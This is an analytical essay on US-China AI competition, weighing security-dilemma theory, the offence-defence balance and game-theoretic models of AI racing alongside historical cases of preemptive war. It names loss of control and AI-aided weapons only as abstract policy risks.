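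How early a state must act also depends on what it would lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before stopping him. Austria had strong powers all round it and would have been in grave danger by the time those intentions were clear. Its foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to interfere early in his neighbours' affairs, though neither country knew more than the other about who was dangerous. Around 1950, Americans had a similar argument over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People now say much the same about superintelligence.

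### Where a training run belongs

To place B's run in the table, A can start with what it can see from outside. A data centre training a model for medicine needs the same chips, cooling and electricity as one training a model for war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Perry World House's collection, contrast this with aircraft and ships, whose military versions are usually recognisable. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and an inspector could tell them apart only by seeing secrets that no state wants to show.

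A rival who looked inside the model still would not know whether it was meant for defense or attack. A model that protects hospitals from hackers has to read software and find its flaws before criminals do, and a model that breaks into power grids needs the same skill. The difference is whether someone repairs the flaws or exploits them, which happens after the training run is over.

The intentions behind the model can also change after training. B's engineers can give it new instructions or adapt it with a much smaller round of training, and a new government can take over the model. B could sincerely train a model for medicine and cyber defence, then turn it against A's power grid two years later without building anything new that A might notice. A might then lack the warning that Jervis thought peaceful states would usually get while an aggressor built its weapons.

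So the run belongs in the top row of the table, where attack and defence look alike. It greatly increases B's capabilities but provides almost no evidence about B's motives. Suppose, for illustration, that A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is aggressive. If an aggressive B would start such a run with 95% probability and a frightened B with 90%, seeing the run should raise A's estimate only to about 21%. If B could instead build something recognisably offensive, and an aggressive B would do so with 80% probability but a frightened B with only 10%, seeing B build it should raise A's estimate to 67%.

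Even if B truthfully said that its model was for defence, that might not reassure A. Each nuclear power deters the others by being able to destroy their cities, so a state that learns to protect its own cities can threaten others more freely. This is why Jervis counted city defences as offensive in the nuclear world. If B proved that it was training its model only to design a perfect missile shield, A would have good reason to worry more.

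Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make attack and defence easier to tell apart, for instance by giving military AI distinct hardware or safety protocols that outsiders can recognise. They point out that some inventions, such as stealth technology, made military equipment look less like its civilian counterpart. Their proposal would help most with AI that is already part of a weapon, and less with a general model in training, which has no settled use and so can't yet be marked as military or civilian.

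### Would advanced AI favour the attacker?

Whether the run belongs on the dangerous side of the top row depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which nobody knows yet. In an attack on the run itself, the attacker has the advantage until training ends and B can copy the model file, because a large data centre is immobile and hard to hide.

A training run can alarm rivals because of what the finished model could do to them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A state with these capabilities might escape nuclear retaliation altogether, and its rivals would have good reason to panic.

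James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AGI will undo nuclear deterrence. Writing in 2025 in Perry World House's collection, he argues that it would do so only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. However capable its AI, the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success, and the defender could lower that chance with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat.

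Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by far stronger states. He reasons that if the United States can't conquer North Korea despite being vastly richer, the growth that AGI might bring would not let either the United States or China conquer the other.

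*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case that tests Fearon's argument. In it, AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond what its designers had expected at the end of its life. The case is an illustration, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues list AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence among the unsettled questions, and none of the experts they interviewed was confident they could predict the future.

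Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A frightened state has many such ways to keep its deterrent, but they take years, and if research sped up tenfold, the state might be exposed before it had finished them. Fearon makes a strong case that deterrence would survive in the long run, but it is less reassuring about the months in which one side thinks it is losing its deterrent. He accepts that mutual fear in a crisis could be dangerous.

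Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional wars, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors would expose them. He also suggests that if each side suspects the other of having secretly broken into its computers, neither will trust its own forces enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a government that doesn't know its systems are compromised may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided, and that both sides may expect to win. Which of these happens depends on whether leaders suspect that their systems are compromised.

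The advantage could also shift between attackers and defenders as the technology improves. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of tools that find flaws in software. A weak tool helps attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders have missed, but a tool that finds nearly every flaw helps defenders, who can fix what it finds before releasing the software. Rivals may therefore have to go through a dangerous period before they reach a safer one.

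Leaders may act before the experts agree. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, another contributor to the collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more to stability than how close it really is. If A's leaders believe that B's training run will produce a weapon that nobody can resist, they may behave as Europe's leaders did in 1914, even if Fearon is right.

### A frightened rival and a greedy one

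Even after A has decided that B is determined to compete, A still doesn't know whether to threaten B or reassure it. Jervis set out this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by contrasting two accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival that is only afraid. The rival takes the threat as proof that its fear was justified and arms further, and the first state takes the new arms as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to a rival that wants more than safety. The rival concludes that the state is weak and keeps demanding more, until it demands something the state will fight for.

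According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both the spiral model and the deterrence model a state adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. People usually illustrate the spiral with 1914 and failed deterrence with the British and French concessions to Hitler in the 1930s. A government that has learned from only one of these cases will apply its lesson to every rival.

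The two models lead to different views of American controls on advanced chips. If China's leaders are mainly afraid, they will see the controls as a sign that the United States means to keep their country weak, and they will spend whatever it takes to make their own chips. If they are mainly greedy, lifting the controls would give a dangerous rival more computing power and lead it to conclude that persistence works. A surge of Chinese spending on chips would not show which model is right, because both predict it.

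This is why a rival's known readiness to compete is a poor guide to policy. Americans who want to be firm with China and Americans who want to reassure it can agree that China is competing hard, and even about how threats work. They disagree about why China is competing. Jervis advised people in such debates to ask what the rival could do that would count as evidence about its intentions. An official who can't name anything that would change his mind about China shouldn't write a trigger for protective measures.

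Better understanding would resolve some spirals but not all. Another handout from MIT OpenCourseWare separates conflicts driven by misperception from "tragic" ones that arise from competition for security itself. To reduce misperception, it recommends that states stop whitewashing the history of their own conduct and study how others see them. This would help Washington and Beijing somewhat. But even if two governments understood each other perfectly well today, each could still fear what the other's model might do under a future leader.

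### What if some states really are greedy?

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that the theory proved much less than its admirers supposed. If every state wanted only security, he wrote, none would have anything to fear. In his view, states arm against each other because at least one of them is an aggressor, and a state that arms against a real aggressor has made no tragic mistake and faces no dilemma. Applied to AI, this would mean that A's fear of B is either baseless, and will fade, or correct.

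In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the best-known statement of offensive realism, John Mearsheimer argued that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions, so the safest course for each is to become as powerful as it can. On this view, a frightened great power behaves much like a greedy one, so its rivals gain little by finding out which it is.

Charles Glaser replied to critics of the theory, including Schweller, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). His central point was that states don't know each other's motives. Even if every state wants only security, the world is peaceful only if each knows this about the others. When they can't be sure, each has good reason to arm, and by arming gives the others more reason to suspect that it is an aggressor. This can happen even when every state judges the evidence correctly, which is why Glaser saw the security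 dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

Glaser also held that the dilemma persists even when one of the states is greedy, because a greedy state can also be afraid. If B wants to dominate its region but also fears for its survival, threatening it may restrain its ambition while adding to its fear. Glaser also rejected Mearsheimer's advice, arguing that more power does not always make a state safer. The rival may respond with something worse, and a selfish state will then prefer restraint. Schweller was right that the cycle starts only if one state has doubts about another, but the United States and China already have plenty of doubts about each other.

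Neither China nor the United States fits neatly into one category. China wants to change the status quo over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, so it wants more than to be left alone. The United States has made AI dominance its official aim. Jervis observed that when a government counts leadership and prestige as part of its security, security becomes competitive almost by definition. The two countries can't both lead, even though both could be safe from attack. An American who thinks his country is safe only if it leads is therefore expecting China to accept insecurity that he would not accept for his own country.

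### Does talk of a race help to create one?

If beliefs can put states in the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds, then people who spread those beliefs are partly responsible for the result. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as though there were one, and argued that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. It could encourage governments to cut corners on safety, make open discussion harder and start the race it described.

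Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding in a 2026 chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion. They also warn that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research, citing *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about the technology industry's part in the supposed race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats in the past. Those groups had better information than the public and stood to gain from a competitive policy.

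In their account, the claim that China is racing could become self-fulfilling, even though China is not obviously racing now. When Americans say that China is racing and that the winner will take everything, Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them. They may then feel compelled to race too, and Americans can say that they were right. A planner in Beijing has plenty of American statements to quote. President Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

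Calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" is misleading. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject the label because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon, though they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI.

Talking about a rivalry as a race can also make people overlook the option of neither side competing. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it recommends building. It never considers the case in which neither builds. The argument that Thompson often hears, that America can't slow down because China won't, leaves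 out much the same possibility, that both countries might slow down.

The claim that talk of a race creates one is plausible, but nobody has shown how strong the effect is. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, well before American officials became preoccupied with AGI. Since then, American companies have released one powerful model after another and the American government has restricted chip sales, which would have worried Chinese leaders even without the talk. Chinese leaders rarely speak in public of racing to superintelligence, but that is weak evidence that they aren't racing, since a government that meant to race in secret would not announce it. American conduct is also less consistent than American speeches. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd in a race for survival.

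Still, talk is easier to change than almost anything else. Mueller advises the country leading in AI not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies shape opinion more than it does and have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

### The case for competing firmly

A rival acting out of fear can still be dangerous, and its apparent fear may turn out to be greed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing hard in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so he thought it mattered a great deal which government got it first. He also thought a lead was good for safety, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure its system is under control,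 while a country two months ahead will be afraid to. Washington could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

The history of the hydrogen bomb gives this view some support. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness, and would have gone ahead anyway. If Chinese leaders think the same way, an American pause would not persuade them to pause too.

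Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed too much. China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in. And an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States as well as stop one abroad.

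Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that rivals will accept rules written by the leader. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could easily say the same about a safety regime if it first heard of it after losing the race.

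These replies weaken the argument for using a lead to dictate terms much more than the argument for having one. If China's leaders do want dominance, an American lead limits their ability to achieve it, and if the United States slowed down alone, it might never get the lead back.

But a lead also gives a country time. In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York concluded that the United States could safely have held off on the hydrogen bomb, because it was strong enough to catch up if the Soviet Union had built one first. In computing power, the United States is now closer to Britain's position after Napoleon than to Austria's, and it can wait for better evidence than a speech and a training run. Its lead could shrink quickly if China stole its best models or if AI research sped up enough. China has far less computing power, so it has more reason to act on early and ambiguous signs.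 American planners should therefore worry about how their own training runs look from Beijing.

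## When does the belief that a rival will race make it rational to race?

A government that can't tell whether its rival is frightened or greedy must still decide how fast to develop AI. The usual argument for moving fast is that the rival will race anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this argument by showing when a belief about the rival changes the government's best choice.

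### Two countries and four numbers

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simple model for RAND. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Four numbers describe the stakes (the payoffs *A* and *B* have nothing to do with Country A and Country B):

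- *A* is what a country gains by coming first.
- *B* is what it gains by coming second and adopting the winner's technology.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country still comes first against a racing one. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer if either of them races, for instance through misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. On average, a country can then expect these payoffs:

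| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is cautious** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival races, the country suffers *c* whatever it does. Racing too raises its chance of coming first from *x* to one half, which is worth *r* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the rival is cautious, racing raises the country's chance by the same amount but also causes *c*, so the net gain is only *r* − *c*.

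When *r* is greater than *c*, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent.

When *c* is greater than *r*, each country does best by doing what the other does. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither country gains by changing only its own choice. Either both countries are cautious or both race.

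Suppose, for example, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that *r* is 16. The country's payoffs then depend on how dangerous racing is:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious, *c* = 10** | 60 | 34 |
| **Races, *c* = 10** | 66 | 50 |
| **Cautious, *c* = 25** | 60 | 19 |
| **Races, *c* = 25** | 51 | 35 |

When *c* is 10, each side races whatever it believes about the other. When *c* is 25, a country should match its rival, so it has to estimate the chance *q* that the rival will be cautious. On average, racing beats caution by *r* − *qc*, so caution is better only if *q* exceeds *r*/*c*, which is 0.64 here. This threshold follows from Abraham and colleagues' table, though they don't state it.

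A country that is 60% confident its rival will hold back should therefore race. If the rival is equally unsure, it will race too, even if neither country is greedy. Each will then get 35, when both could have had 60 by holding back.

So a belief about the rival matters only when *c* is greater than *r*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, one of which is that another actor is racing or is likely to. In RAND's model, a country in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't need that assumption, because it would race even against a rival it knew was cautious. An American official who says the United States must race *because* China is racing implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the danger outweighs the gains from racing and that the United States should hold back if China would.

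Even then, a government needs to know whether its rival will race this time, rather than whether the rival is disposed to compete. In the coordination game, both countries have that disposition, since each would race against a racing rival. Whether the rival does race depends partly on what it expects the government to do.

### How much trust is enough?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, assuming their table is read in the way that fits their text. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is greater than one in nine.

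One in nine (about 11%) is far less than 64%, and the difference comes entirely from the numbers chosen for the examples. Showing that the race is a trust dilemma therefore doesn't show that a government has enough trust to stop racing. Showing that also requires an estimate of the payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a larger payoff from winning a race to superintelligence also means greater danger. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be terrible. Such a system would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and it would give whoever ran it enormous power over their own country.

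RAND's model treats the prize and the danger as independent, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. If *c* is instead always 40% of the gap between *A* and *B*, and *x* is still 0.3, the threshold is 50% whether the gap is 80 or 8,000. Arguing that superintelligence would be more decisive therefore strengthens the case for racing only if the danger grows more slowly than the prize.

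A state that cares only about its survival may still prefer to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of China doing so at only 5%, it would stop. The decision depends on the estimate of what China will do, and an error of a few percentage points could reverse it.

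A different assumption about what states want can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the measure leaves out the danger of a disaster, which amounts to setting *c* at zero. The conclusion holds for governments that think only about relative power, but it doesn't establish whether governments do think that way, or would still do so after a serious accident.

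### If the rival has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a terrible disaster would not stop countries from racing, though many people expect it would. In his model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI that becomes safer the longer they work on it. The first to deploy wins nearly everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it isn't.

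Some example numbers illustrate the formulas in an earlier draft, Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025). Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 50, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 200 in a disaster. The leader expects to gain 40 from the prize, lose 40 to the risk of disaster and spend 10 on deployment, for a total of −10. The follower gets no prize but faces the same risk, so it expects −40. A side that believes its rival will deploy therefore does better to deploy first, even though it expects a loss either way.

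The expected loss of 40 from disaster appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, it covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 62.5. If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper limit would rise to 512.5 and the lower limit would stay the same, so it would be rational to deploy at an expected loss for a wider range of prizes.

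The result is much the same in RAND's model, where a country whose rival is certain to race should race too, however large *c* is. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as the default. Because his result assumes a race, it can't show that the United States should treat China as racing. Specialists disagree about whether China is racing.

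The disaster cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting only because the rival would deploy an equally unsafe system at the same moment. If the rival is a year from being ready, waiting allows a year of safety work. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leader wait in this way. He adds that a laggard might rush out an unsafe system if it saw that the leader was about to win. In both cases, the best choice depends on how close the rival is to finishing, and a very eager rival may still be far from finishing.

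Each side may also think its own system is safer. Suppose both put their own chance of a safe system at 80% and the other's at 60%. If a disaster costs 200, each sees an extra benefit of 40 in deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so each would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. They can't both be right about who is safer, so when a government or company says it has to win because its rivals are careless, others should ask how it knows.

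RAND's table makes a similarly questionable assumption that if one country races, both suffer *c* even when the cautious country comes first. This makes sense if the harm is a war that racing provokes, but not if it comes from an unsafe system that the racer never finished. If the countries instead suffer *c* only when a racer wins, then with *c* at 25, a country would need to be 85% confident of its rival's caution before being cautious itself, up from 64%. But if *c* is large enough, such as 60, the country should be cautious even against a rival that is certain to race, because its own caution lowers the chance of disaster.

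### When each side can respond

Countries can change their pace over time. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They examine a rule called a grim trigger, under which both countries stay cautious until one races, and both race from then on.

Whether the rule works depends partly on the returns from AI before AGI arrives. If cautious development yields higher returns in that period than racing does, both sides have an extra reason to stick to it. If the returns are the same at either pace, the condition for keeping the agreement reduces to (1 − *p*)*r* < *c*, where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.

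When *r* is 16 and *c* is 10, two countries choosing only once would both race. If they choose repeatedly and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both can stay cautious, because a country that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, which it probably won't. The temptation to cheat is then 10% of 16, or 1.6, well below *c*. If the chance per round rises to 70%, the temptation rises to 11.2, which exceeds *c*, and the agreement fails.

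A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond to it. Cheating becomes more attractive when slow detection makes rounds longer, and also as AGI gets closer. An agreement that works while AGI is far off may therefore fail when AGI is near, which is when it matters most. If both sides knew exactly which round would be the last, they would expect cheating in that round, so they would have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

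A grim trigger responds to what a country does. Each side already assumes that the other would race if it saw an advantage, so more evidence of this doesn't set off the trigger. But a single false alarm would end the agreement for good, and the rule works only if the two sides have some way to check on each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

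They find that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low enough. When the danger is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what they expect of each other. When the danger is high, it no longer makes sense for both to race all the time, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows down.

The last result differs from RAND's because the two models make different assumptions about how the danger arises. In RAND's model, one racing country is enough to cause the full harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader who slows down makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. Their model fits a country or company that is ahead and fears losing control of its own system. It fits a laggard less well, because a laggard's pause doesn't reduce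 the danger the leader creates.

In one of their examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead must decide whether to slow down. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, the firm gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Misplaced trust therefore costs it about 1.5%. If the rival instead stops racing once it has caught up, slowing down is worth about 0.370, so the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance of this. The leader loses little by testing its rival's intentions here because it can see the result and start racing again.

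Secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep to a safe pace. AI companies often have stronger models in house than those they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a rival sees a new model only after a fixed delay. In part of the middle range, firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm that cheats builds too large a lead before anyone notices. Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by going at the safe pace.

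Countries can also respond to a racing rival by attacking its project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but both choose sabotage. Adding preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible increases the pressure to compete. Repeating the game also makes matters worse, although it can support restraint in RAND's model, so repeated dealings between rivals do not guarantee peace. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

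### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score, ability minus precautions, wins. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

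How much the teams dislike losing to each other also matters. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while at 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. Suppose there are two teams, and that ability can add up to 1.5 points to a team's score while dropping every precaution adds 1 point. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
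|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The teams are safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners. But when there is less enmity, knowing every team's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the bottom row shows. Less enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know.

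This is weaker evidence than it seems against agreements that require rivals to reveal their progress, because the teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what they later see. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, seeing what a rival does helps because it lets a country or firm punish cheating. The kind of information also matters. Learning how capable a rival is may reveal a close contest, while learning that it has kept its promise to go slowly gives reason to hold back. Inspectors would ideally confirm that a rival has kept its promise without revealing too much about its capability, but a training run is evidence of both.

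### How far do the assumptions hold?

RAND's model has two countries, each of which controls its companies. In practice, a Chinese planner judging whether the United States will be cautious has to guess whether Washington could restrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are also racing each other. With more rivals, a country needs more confidence in each one. If any one of three rivals could bring on *c* by racing, and their choices are independent, a country that needs 64% confidence that nobody will race must be about 86% confident in each.

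The model also gives both countries the same chances and payoffs, but a country with a large lead may gain little by racing. If racing would raise its chance of coming first by only 5 percentage points, and the payoff gap between first and second place is still 80, then *r* falls from 16 to 4. With *c* at 25, the country then needs only 16% confidence in its rival to justify holding back.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level and care more about being overtaken than about catastrophe. When the gap is wider, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. Between the United States and China, the gap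 is wide in computing power but much narrower in the quality of the best models. Roussel and colleagues think a pause would serve both countries' interests only under limited conditions for now, but that growing concern about the danger is widening those conditions.

The assumption of a single winner may also be wrong. If the country that comes second can copy AGI cheaply and soon, *B* is close to *A* and racing gains little. With *B* at 80 instead of 20, *r* is again only 4. If coming second were better, because the follower could learn from the leader's mistakes, caution would be best whatever the rival did. A Chinese government that cares mainly about putting AI to use may see the contest this way, while Americans who expect the first AGI to settle everything take the opposite view. The two governments would then be playing different games and might misread each other's choices.

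The assumption that both sides agree on the danger may be the most fragile. If *r* stays at 16 but American leaders put *c* at 10 and Chinese leaders put it at 25, the Americans will race whatever they expect of China, so reassurance from Beijing would not stop them. The Chinese would rather hold back, but they will race too because they can see that the Americans will. Both countries would have reason to slow down only if the Americans first came to think that racing was more dangerous.

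## How often has fear of a rival's future strength led to an attack?

Most of these models let a country choose only how fast to develop AI. In practice, a country that expects to lose can also attack the leader before the leader finishes. Fear of a rival has led governments to attack, but much more often it has not.

### Why attack a rival you would rather live with?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar, guessing this, may shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

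Suppose Country A would lose 40 units in a war if it struck first, 100 if Country B did, and nothing if there were peace. Striking brings A a certain loss of 40, while waiting brings an expected loss of 100 times the chance that B will strike. A should therefore wait unless it thinks that chance is above 40%. If B faces the same losses and each side sees a 15% chance that the other will attack, both wait. If new weapons cut the loss from striking first to 10, the same 15% suspicion leads both to attack, though neither has become more hostile.

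This fear is little reason for A to bomb B's training run, because destroying the data centre would not disarm B's missiles. The fear would matter more if each side had a finished model that could disable the other's forces within minutes.

War is wasteful, so rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Both would be better off if Weakville handed over 80% of what they would have fought over. Such bargains can fail because each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength, or because one side can't commit to keeping the bargain later.

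*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, analyses both kinds of failure. The second is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to use its future strength against a declining one, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is strong.

A two-period example shows how this can lead to war. A and B divide something worth 100 in each period. If they fight now, A has an 80% chance of winning, the winner takes everything in both periods, and each side loses 10 from the war. Fighting now is worth 150 to A (80% of 200, minus 10) and 30 to B (20% of 200, minus 10).

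Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave A 160 in total and B 40. But B can't give A more than the 100 available now, so A would need another 60 later. Suppose that by then B's growth has cut A's chance of winning a war to 20%. B could expect 70 from fighting in the second period, so it won't accept 40, and A can keep at most 30. A's best total from peace is therefore 130, which is less than the 150 it expects from war, so A attacks.

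Whether A attacks depends mainly on how far it expects to decline. The third column below assumes B gives A everything in the first period. The range depends on how hard each side bargains in the second period.

| A's later chance of winning | A's payoff from war now | A's payoff from peace | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 160 to 180 | Keeps the peace |
| 50% | 150 | 140 to 160 | Depends on the bargaining |
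| 20% | 150 | 110 to 130 | Attacks |

The example assumes that both sides foresee the shift in power, that they value the two periods equally, and that B can neither slow its own growth nor find anyone to enforce its promise. It also assumes that one war settles the dispute permanently. If a strike only postponed B's rise, A would suffer the losses of war and still face the same decline afterwards. If war inflicted larger losses, of 100 on each side, fighting now would be worth only 60 to A, so A would do better to take the 100 on offer and accept whatever came next.

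In the example, A attacks because of the terms it would have to accept from a stronger B, even if B would never start a war. A government that reasons this way cares less about B's willingness to compete than about how strong it expects B to become, and an exaggerated forecast can cause a war as easily as an accurate one.

### Counting the wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 broke out mainly because the attacker thought it was about to be attacked: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Other motives played a part even in these. One reason Reiter gave for the rarity of such wars is that a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies and its own public.

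Three of the 67 wars, or about 4%, were preemptive, but that is not the share of governments that attacked when they feared an attack. Calculating that share would require a complete list of the crises in which leaders feared an attack and waited, which nobody has. There have been many such crises, including several between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the share is probably low.

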